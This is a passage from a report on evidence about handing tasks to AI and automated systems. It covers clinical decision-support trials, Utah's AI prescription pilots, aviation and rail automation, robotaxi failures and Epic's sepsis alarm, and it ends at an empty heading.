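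Staff of Penda and OpenAI carried out the first large study, which covered 39,849 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by doctors who read the notes. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits, which implies that the doctors found such errors in about a third of visits without the tool. But when the clinics called patients afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could explain.

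Researchers from outside both companies then led a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | With AI | Without AI |
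|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital stays | 14 | 17 |

The AI group had slightly more failures, but the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other group, while another had 90 and 585, respectively. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool might prevent up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or cause one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least in clinics that already check their staff's work as closely as Penda does.

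The officers' notes did improve, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate in the AI group. This matches the earlier study and suggests that better ratings don't translate directly into healthier patients. Many of these patients had infections, and most would have recovered within two weeks whatever the officer did.

The trial also provides some of the best evidence on harmful advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. Most of the advice was good, so officers probably ignored too much of it, and the trial may understate what the tool could do.

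Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no non-inferiority margin. Showing a modest effect on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial compared officers who had AI with officers who didn't, so it can't show whether the model could replace an officer, let alone a doctor.

### Do the results apply to current models?

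All of these studies tested models that companies have since replaced. O1-preview was 19 months old when its results appeared in *Science* in April 2026. GPT-4o, the model in the Kenyan trial and one of the three in Bean's study, is older, although the trial used a May 2025 version. Gemini 2.5 Pro also dates from 2025.

Newer models very probably do at least as well on written cases. On 70 of the journal cases, GPT-4 named the exact diagnosis or a very close one 72.9% of the time, compared with 88.6% for o1-preview. Brodeur and colleagues expect newer models to match or improve on their results, but they didn't test any.

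It is less clear whether newer models would do better with the public. A model that knows more medicine still can't use a symptom the user doesn't mention. One that asks better questions and gives a single clear recommendation could reduce both losses that Bean and colleagues found, but researchers would have to test this with real users.

MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test* reports discouraging results from a study of a more recent product, OpenAI's health chatbot. In 52% of the cases that doctors considered emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within a day or two or seeking other non-urgent care. It did well on obvious emergencies such as strokes, but sometimes missed early respiratory failure and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Excellent diagnosis scores therefore don't guarantee good advice on when to go to hospital.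 The study doesn't show that the chatbot makes people less safe, though, since people without one also underestimate urgency.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) explains that state and federal laws don't allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signalled it wouldn't intervene. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

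Utah's Doctronic pilot gives AI a much narrower task than diagnosis. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* sets out three phases, and in the first a licensed professional must authorise every renewal. Doctors are to review the first 250 patients. Even if none of them came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as 1.2%, which would be alarming for a routine renewal.

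Doctronic gave regulators a comparison of its AI with human clinicians on 500 urgent care cases, according to Deseret News (2026). This is weak evidence that the AI can decide whether someone should stay on a drug they have taken for years, because diagnosing a new complaint is a different task.

In May, Utah released results from the first five months of its AI prescription refill pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and the doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. Some of those disagreements may reflect personal preference rather than an error by the AI, and two doctors reviewing the same requests would also disagree at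 times. Without knowing how often doctors disagree with each other, we can't tell whether the AI is better or worse than a doctor at this task.

The sample was small and the reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own, so the state has started an independent review. The state's AI office received no reports of serious safety incidents in about the first three months, and Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

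In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board demanded that the state shut the pilot down immediately, arguing that automated renewals skip important clinical checks, but the state refused (Medical Economics, 2026). A renewal can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition has changed, which an AI without access to the patient's medical record may miss. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require that access. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes to the pilot, including stricter rules on records and continuity of care, outside checks of the data, and the removal of one drug.

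Responsibility for an AI's mistakes is also unsettled. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided whether the company behind an AI has the same responsibility. Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance for its AI.

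In October, Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). They cover refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and, for the first time, initial prescriptions. The initial-prescription pilot, from Nolla Health, is for acne and has three stages of doctors' review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Choosing a first treatment is closer to a doctor's job than renewing an old one, but acne is rarely dangerous, so even a good record with acne would be weak evidence for letting AI prescribe heart drugs.

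## What do aviation and rail show about handing control to machines?

Most automatic systems in aircraft and trains are older and rule-based, so they are precedents for how people come to trust a machine rather than examples of AI. The successful ones mostly started in narrow conditions, and regulators or operators widened those conditions as evidence accumulated. Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed after Boeing gave one of the model's automatic systems more control over the plane without properly redoing the safety analysis.

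### Landing in fog

In the years after the Second World War, fog could close Heathrow for days at a time, which gave British engineers a strong reason to automate landing. A government research unit demonstrated an automatic landing in July 1950 and had completed more than 2,000 by October 1958. Its head, John Charnley, wrote in 1959 that the system landed "much more precisely" than a human pilot. On that measure, machines had surpassed people six years before airline passengers were first aboard for even a partly automatic landing.

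The method has changed little since. Two radio beams from the ground mark the runway's centre line and the correct descent slope, and the autopilot follows both. Near the ground the slope beam becomes unreliable, so the aircraft switches to a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the surface. At about 50 feet, the autopilot raises the nose and reduces power to soften the touchdown, a manoeuvre called the flare. After touchdown it keeps following the centre-line beam along the runway.

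Lumsden's *Autoland Development for the VC10* says the British regulator required the risk of a fatal accident to be below one in ten million automatic landings. *The necessity for all weather operations* (1969) reports that the head of the research unit called this a higher standard than anyone had yet attained. By the rule of three, proving that a system met this standard by counting landings would take 30 million without a fatal accident. The Trident, the British airliner that used automatic landing most, had made about 50,000 in service by 1980. Even with no fatal accidents, that many landings would show only that the risk was below about one in 17,000.

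Engineers therefore had to argue from the design that a system was safe enough. If an autopilot failed dangerously in one landing in 10,000, for example, two that failed independently would both fail in one in 100 million, which easily meets the target. But if a shared fault, such as a bad power supply, disabled both once in a million landings, the system would miss the target by a factor of ten. The Trident had three channels with no parts in common, and any two that agreed could outvote the third. The VC10, a long-range airliner of the same period, had two autopilots, each with its own monitoring equipment and power supplies.

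Landings in service still provided useful evidence, because each one showed how accurately the aircraft touched down and whether any equipment had stopped working. *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971) describes how British European Airways used flight recorders on its Tridents to support its case for landing in thicker fog.

### Lowering the limits

On 10 June 1965, eighty passengers landed at Heathrow in a Trident whose autopilot performed the flare. MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* (2026) says that neither pilot touched the controls, but a notice from the time, *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), calls it an "Autoflare" landing, in which the autopilot controlled only the aircraft's pitch while a pilot steered. The 1965 account is more believable because the regulator had approved only Autoflare, just a week earlier.

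Regulators grade landings in poor visibility by category. The limits for Categories I and II come from the Federal Aviation Agency's *All-Weather Landing Systems* (1963), converted to metres. The 75-metre figure comes from a pilots' forum thread, *Tridents and the Autoland system* (2013).

| Category | Pilot must see the runway by | Minimum visibility | Trident approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet | about 800 m | from the start |
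| II | 100 feet | about 400 m | 1968 |
| IIIA | below 100 feet, if at all | about 200 m | 1972 |
| IIIB | lower still, if at all | about 75 m | 1975 |

The last step came 25 years after the first demonstration. At Category II, the captain could still watch the final seconds of the landing and take over. In the thickest fog, the captain could see little, so the system had to keep working after a fault.

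The VC10's automatic landing system never got that far. Its first phase of trials included more than 150 automatic touchdowns, but then a third aircraft of the same type floated too far along the runway before landing. The engineers had to reprogram the flare computer to tolerate differences between individual aircraft. The finished system was accurate to within inches at 150 feet, but it kept disconnecting itself for no good reason. British Airways dropped it in 1973. Lumsden adds that VC10s seldom encountered fog on their routes, so the airline had little to gain from fixing the system.

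In the thickest fog, European rules now require either automatic landing or a head-up system that shows guidance in the pilot's line of sight, according to EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability*. Human pilots still do better in strong gusts. A Boeing 747-400, for example, may land automatically only in crosswinds of up to 25 knots. Whether automatic systems land better than people therefore depends on the weather, and on airliners two pilots supervise them in either case.

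### When the pilot can't fly

In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure, flew on for nearly four hours with unresponsive pilots, and crashed, killing all six people aboard. The Air Current reports that this accident directly inspired the avionics company Garmin's Emergency Autoland system. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified it in May 2020, for the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop.

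Anyone aboard can start the system by pressing a button. It can also start by itself, for example if the aircraft flies erratically and the pilot doesn't respond to prompts. It picks an airport using terrain, weather, fuel and runway data, avoids high ground and storms on the way, and broadcasts its plans to air traffic controllers. It then lowers the flaps and wheels, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine (Garmin, 2020). A pilot can cancel it at any time with one button.

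The human baseline here is a passenger who can't fly the plane. The CAA, Britain's aviation regulator, describes the system as an attempt to save an aircraft that might otherwise be lost. That justifies a far looser safety target than for airliners. Garmin's early flight tests included about 630 automatic landings. Even if all of them succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as one in 200. No airline could accept that rate, but it would give a passenger beside an unconscious pilot an excellent chance of landing safely.

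Garmin's Autoland system was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin lost pressure. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the pilots stayed conscious and put on oxygen masks, and that the system took over automatically, flew the plane to an airport near Denver and landed it. The system's radio messages wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation".

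The pilots chose to leave Autoland on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains, they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and the system offered no way to use only part of it. The operator said in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* that the pilots watched the system throughout and were ready to take over. The landing was therefore closer to supervised automation than to the case the system was built for, although nobody had to intervene.

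By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Garmin Autoland, but only one emergency use had been recorded (Daleo, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, 2026). That use succeeded, but a single success is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to 95%. Nearly all the evidence of the system's reliability still comes from tests. Regulators have nevertheless extended approval from single-engine turboprops to piston aircraft in 2025 and a twin-engine jet in February 2026, certifying each new type separately (AIN, *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market*, 2026).

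### Fighter jets and the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from the force of a turn. Such crashes account for 75% of deaths in the F-16, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory says its automatic system, Auto GCAS, can prevent 98% of them.

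The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. It also keeps calculating an escape maneuver, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up hard. When waiting any longer would bring that maneuver too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the maneuver, and then returns control to the pilot.

The timing matters because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. In a dive that loses 600 feet every second, a system that acted two seconds earlier would intervene 1,200 feet higher, where an alert pilot may have the dive under control. Pilots would want to switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The designers therefore made avoiding the ground only their third priority, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way. Acting at the last moment keeps false alarms rare, but it leaves little room for an error in the map or the aircraft's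 position.

Research began in the mid-1980s, and the Air Force fielded the system on the F-16 about thirty years later, in 2014, and on the F-35 in 2019. Part of the delay came from having to persuade the Air Force to pay for it. Air Combat Command credits the approval largely to research by Mapes, who calculated that each dollar spent would save $65 worth of aircraft.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a forecast that it would save 14 aircraft and 10 people over the F-16's remaining life, so the number of people saved has already passed the forecast. Lockheed Martin makes the system, and its counts depend on judging what would have happened without it. That judgment is easy in the case described in Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, where the trainee had lost consciousness,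 but harder when the pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. Comparing crashes into the ground per flight hour before and after 2014 would provide stronger evidence.

### Driverless metros

Trains ran without drivers long before cars did. London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with trains that ran automatically between stations, while an operator in the cab worked the doors and started each run. In 1981, Kobe in Japan opened a line with no driver aboard, and Lille in France followed in 1983.

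A metro has an unusually simple operating domain. The train can't steer, the track is in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind fences, and every other vehicle belongs to the same operator. A central system tracks the trains and limits how far each one may go. Many lines also have platform doors that keep people off the track. Above all, a train that loses contact or detects a fault can usually just stop, whereas an aircraft can't stop in flight and a car that stops in traffic may cause a crash.

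Driverless lines have had few serious accidents. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at the end of the line and about 200 people were hurt. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, and the train ran backwards into a buffer, injuring more than a dozen people. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after getting caught in the doors at a platform. The worst recent collision on a driverless line, which injured 213 people in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, involved an empty train that a person was driving.

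Having an operator aboard doesn't always help. In Washington in 2009, faulty track equipment failed to detect a stationary train, and another train under automatic control ran into it. The operator hit the emergency brake too late, and nine people died.

It is hard to say how much safer driverless metros are than those with drivers. Most driverless lines are new, with modern signals and platform doors, which would protect passengers on any train. Paris offers a closer comparison, because it converted Line 1, which dates from 1900, to driverless running in 2011 and 2012. But the city added platform doors at the same time, so the effect of removing the driver is hard to separate from the effect of the doors.

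Main-line railways are much harder to automate because they have level crossings, animals, trespassers, fallen trees, and trains of many ages and owners using different signals. A train braking from 200 kilometres per hour at 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 2.2 kilometres to stop. A driver often can't see that far, so neither a person nor a camera on the train can prevent every collision. The driver is still useful for dealing with breakdowns, reporting hazards and helping passengers leave a stranded train.

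Removing the driver also saves less money, because one driver may move hundreds of passengers or thousands of tonnes of freight. The mining company Rio Tinto is an exception. In 2018, it began running driverless iron-ore trains over hundreds of kilometres of its own track in the remote north-west of Australia. The trains carry no passengers and pass few crossings, and staff monitor them from a control centre in Perth.

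### Whom should a pilot obey?

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots of possible collisions with other aircraft. It exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft, estimates how soon they will be closest, and advises the pilots to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend. Pilots normally carry out the advice themselves.

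On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 were on crossing paths at the same altitude over Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Russian jet's collision-avoidance system advised its crew to climb, while the 757's system advised its crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller's instruction and the 757's crew followed their system's advice, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

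Either plan would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. Neither the controller nor the machines had access to what the other was telling the crews, and the rules at the time weren't clear enough about which took priority. A near miss between two Japanese airliners had exposed the same conflict 17 months earlier, but the international rules had not yet changed.

In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow collision-avoidance advice even if it contradicts a controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This gave the system priority over the controller only when seconds remained to avoid a collision and the system had better information about the other aircraft's height. Controllers still direct traffic the rest of the time. Some Airbus aircraft have since gained autopilots that can carry out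 these maneuvers automatically.

### When the autopilot gives up

Air France 447 was crossing the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One of the co-pilots pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

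The aircraft was flyable when the crew took over, and the airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. But the stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The computer treated very low airspeed readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The pilots also had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

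This accident complicates any comparison between autopilots and pilots. The autopilot flew the routine part of the flight and returned control when its instruments failed, so a simple count of accidents would attribute this one to the crew alone. A fair comparison has to assess the autopilot and crew together, including what happens after the autopilot hands back control.

### Widening the conditions on evidence

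The successful systems began with a task narrow enough to check. The Trident's autopilot first controlled only the flare, in weather clear enough for the pilots to see, and metros started on new, closed lines. Wider use then required evidence about the new conditions, such as touchdown accuracy in service or a separate approval for each aircraft type. This sometimes took decades, but if something failed in the early stages, a person could usually recover or the train could stop.

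Boeing expanded the role of MCAS, an automated system on the 737 MAX, without enough new evidence. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when it seemed too high. Boeing first intended the system for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. During development, the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees each time, but did not fully reassess what would happen if it malfunctioned.

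MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for the angle of the oncoming air, so a single false reading could set it off repeatedly. The three-channel Trident had avoided this weakness half a century earlier. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds, yet left the system out of the pilots' manuals. The MAX carried passengers for 17 months without a fatal accident before a Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later. The two crashes killed 346 people.

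After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators grounded it worldwide only after the second crash. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once each time the nose rose too high, and never push the nose down more than the pilots could counter by pulling back on the controls.

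## What failures can a good average record hide?

A system can do well on average and still be dangerous if it fails where people never would, or if its failures are concentrated in particular groups or places. Copies of a system may also share a flaw that makes them all fail at once. Every 737 MAX had the same flaw, yet the aircraft's early record was good. A good record in one setting also may not carry over to another.

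### The Cruise car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her too. According to Cruise, the car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her. InsideEVs reported a speed of up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Pulling over makes sense after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard. But a human driver who had just hit a pedestrian head-on would almost certainly know it, and would not drive on without finding out where she was.

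Cruise recalled 950 cars and estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers have a crash involving serious injury or death about once every 4.7 million miles, according to the baseline Waymo uses. So the fault alone would have added crashes at 5% to 47% of the human rate. An otherwise very safe fleet could have kept the fault and still had fewer serious crashes per mile than the average human driver.

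A crash count would also have recorded the event as one collision, started by a human driver. Only a detailed account would have revealed the dragging, and Cruise didn't give a clear one. Its staff met regulators the next day and meant to play the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, found that connection problems disrupted the video in all but one of those first meetings. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud, and that they showed journalists an incomplete video because the company was fixated on the other driver's blame.

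SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024) reports that the law firm found no intentional deception but called the company's approach to disclosure "passive, nontransparent". California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, according to Luu's summary of the firm's report, and the state's utilities commission also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise never returned to driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

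### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo rolled out software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of what went wrong. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out.

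Human drivers also pass stopped school buses, but usually because they are impatient or haven't noticed the signals. Few would stop correctly and then drive on as a courtesy to the bus driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a news report about a Waymo car passing a stopped school bus in Atlanta, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and recalled 3,067 cars in December. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school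 bus passing* (2025) says the company declined because it believed its fixes were sufficient.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a bus that was loading children in Austin. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, the car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. This failure differed from the one in September because the software had stopped the car and requested help, and a person gave it the wrong answer. The investigators have since added another Austin event, from 25 March, according to Audacy.

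On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the fleet drove many more miles afterward. At its average pace for 2025, the fleet would have driven about 20 million miles in the roughly two months the original fault was active. It drove about 101 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone. If the two periods had the same number of incidents, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 80%.

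Outsiders can't do this calculation properly because the total number of incidents is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. This is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time and not every violation leads to a citation.

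### A test car that wasn't ready

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then about 350 feet away and could have stopped in roughly 100 feet.

Uber's software classed the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched among these several times. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road. It never classed her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers hadn't accounted for pedestrians away from a crossing. With 1.2 seconds left, the software detected that a collision was imminent, but it then waited one second, a delay the engineers had added so that false alarms wouldn't cause needless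 braking.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them. The operator at the wheel, whose job was to catch such failures, was looking at a phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators.

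The Uber test fleet's earlier crashes did not show how the software would handle a person crossing in the middle of a block, which the engineers could have tested on a closed track. The NTSB counted 37 crashes in automated mode over the previous 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so someone reading the list might have concluded that other drivers were the problem.

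### Closed lanes and flooded roads

Failures concentrated in a few places barely affect an average. Suppose a driverless car is 80% safer than human drivers on ordinary roads but five times as dangerous near roadworks, where it drives 1% of its miles. Its overall risk is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 5, or about 0.25 times the human risk, so it is still 75% safer overall even though road workers face five times the danger they would from human drivers.

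Waymo's cars have had trouble with freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six times in April 2026 when cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. They had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding another hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and resumed it after updating the software in June.

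*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars for entering closed freeway lanes. A second recall that day concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) counts 11 entries into closed lanes and says the cars are staying off freeways because Waymo has no final fix. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so entries into closed freeway lanes wouldn't affect its results, however often they happened.

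Flooding is another example. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars off fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. The danger was limited to a few roads on a few days, but a passenger there could have drowned.

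Failures can also fall more heavily on some groups of people, as with the eye-screening software that raised more false alarms for Black patients than for White ones. A hospital or regulator can find such gaps only by measuring each group or place separately, which takes much more data because each needs enough cases of its own.

### When the whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires of human drivers, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed and left cars waiting in the road.

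A fleet whose cars all follow a cautious rule for asking for help can run well on an ordinary day and mostly stop during a power cut. In an invented fleet of 800 cars, each car asks for help every 80 minutes, which makes 10 requests a minute, and 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. During a power cut, every moving car asks after 8 minutes, so requests arrive faster than the assistants can answer them. The queue grows until only 160 cars are moving, because 160 cars produce the 20 requests a minute that the assistants can handle. The other 640 are stopped, each for about half an hour.

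During San Francisco's December power outage, more than 1,500 Waymos stalled, according to the county transportation authority, SFCTA. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that Waymo's own data show nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. One car can stop several times, so the number of cars was probably lower. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire itself. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and that one caller waited 53 minutes.

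None of this would appear in a count of injury crashes, because a stationary car seldom injures anyone directly and nobody counts a patient in a delayed ambulance as a road casualty. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that frozen robotaxis could do more harm in an earthquake, flood or fire.

Human drivers' failures are more spread out than those of robotaxis, which can share a fault. If each of 1,000 drivers breaks down one day in 1,000, about one is stuck on a typical day. If a shared fault stops 1,000 robotaxis together on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but on that day they block the whole city. Calculations of how much confidence a given number of miles justifies mostly assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A hundred million miles of driving provides a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes, but its evidence about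 how the cars handle city-wide power cuts is limited by the number of power cuts it includes.

The stall also raises doubts about what counts as driverless. Under the industry's scale, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without human help. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for that state. Without one, a company could argue that stopping in the middle of an intersection is good enough.

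### The sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, built an alarm that uses those records to score each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had it by 2021.

Epic reported that 76% to 83% of the time, its sepsis model would score a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside test in 2021, covering 38,455 stays at their own hospital, and got 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Their results below are per 1,000 hospital stays, with the alarm set within the range Epic recommended.

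| | Per 1,000 stays |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
| Patients who set off the alarm | 181 |
| Patients with sepsis who set it off | 22 |
| The same, where staff had not given antibiotics in time | 5 |
| Patients with sepsis whom it missed | 44 |

The alarm went off for nearly a fifth of patients but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only about 5 of the 181 alarms could have prompted earlier treatment.

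Part of the gap arose because Wong and colleagues identified sepsis from clinical criteria, while Epic had relied more on billing records. Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the alarm to their hospital, as it advises customers to do. But the 63% doesn't depend on the alarm's cut-off, so tuning the cut-off couldn't have raised it.

The software also used doctors' actions, such as orders for antibiotics, as clues. These clues make a model look accurate without making it useful, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. In 2024, another Michigan team measured this effect. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the team counted scores from the whole hospital stay, 62% when it counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% when it counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

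Even a hospital that has tested the alarm can't rely on the result indefinitely, because its patients can change. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the share of patients who set off the alarm on a typical day at 24 American hospitals rose from 9% to 21%, even though the software hadn't changed.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 that relies less on antibiotic orders and uses a more standard definition of sepsis. Epic recommends that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. These changes address the main criticisms, but each hospital still has to check its own version. The original version did help in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, where patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff, including pharmacists, saw its alerts. An alarm's value depends on how staff respond to it as well as on how well it ranks patients.

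### Can a fleet learn faster than people?

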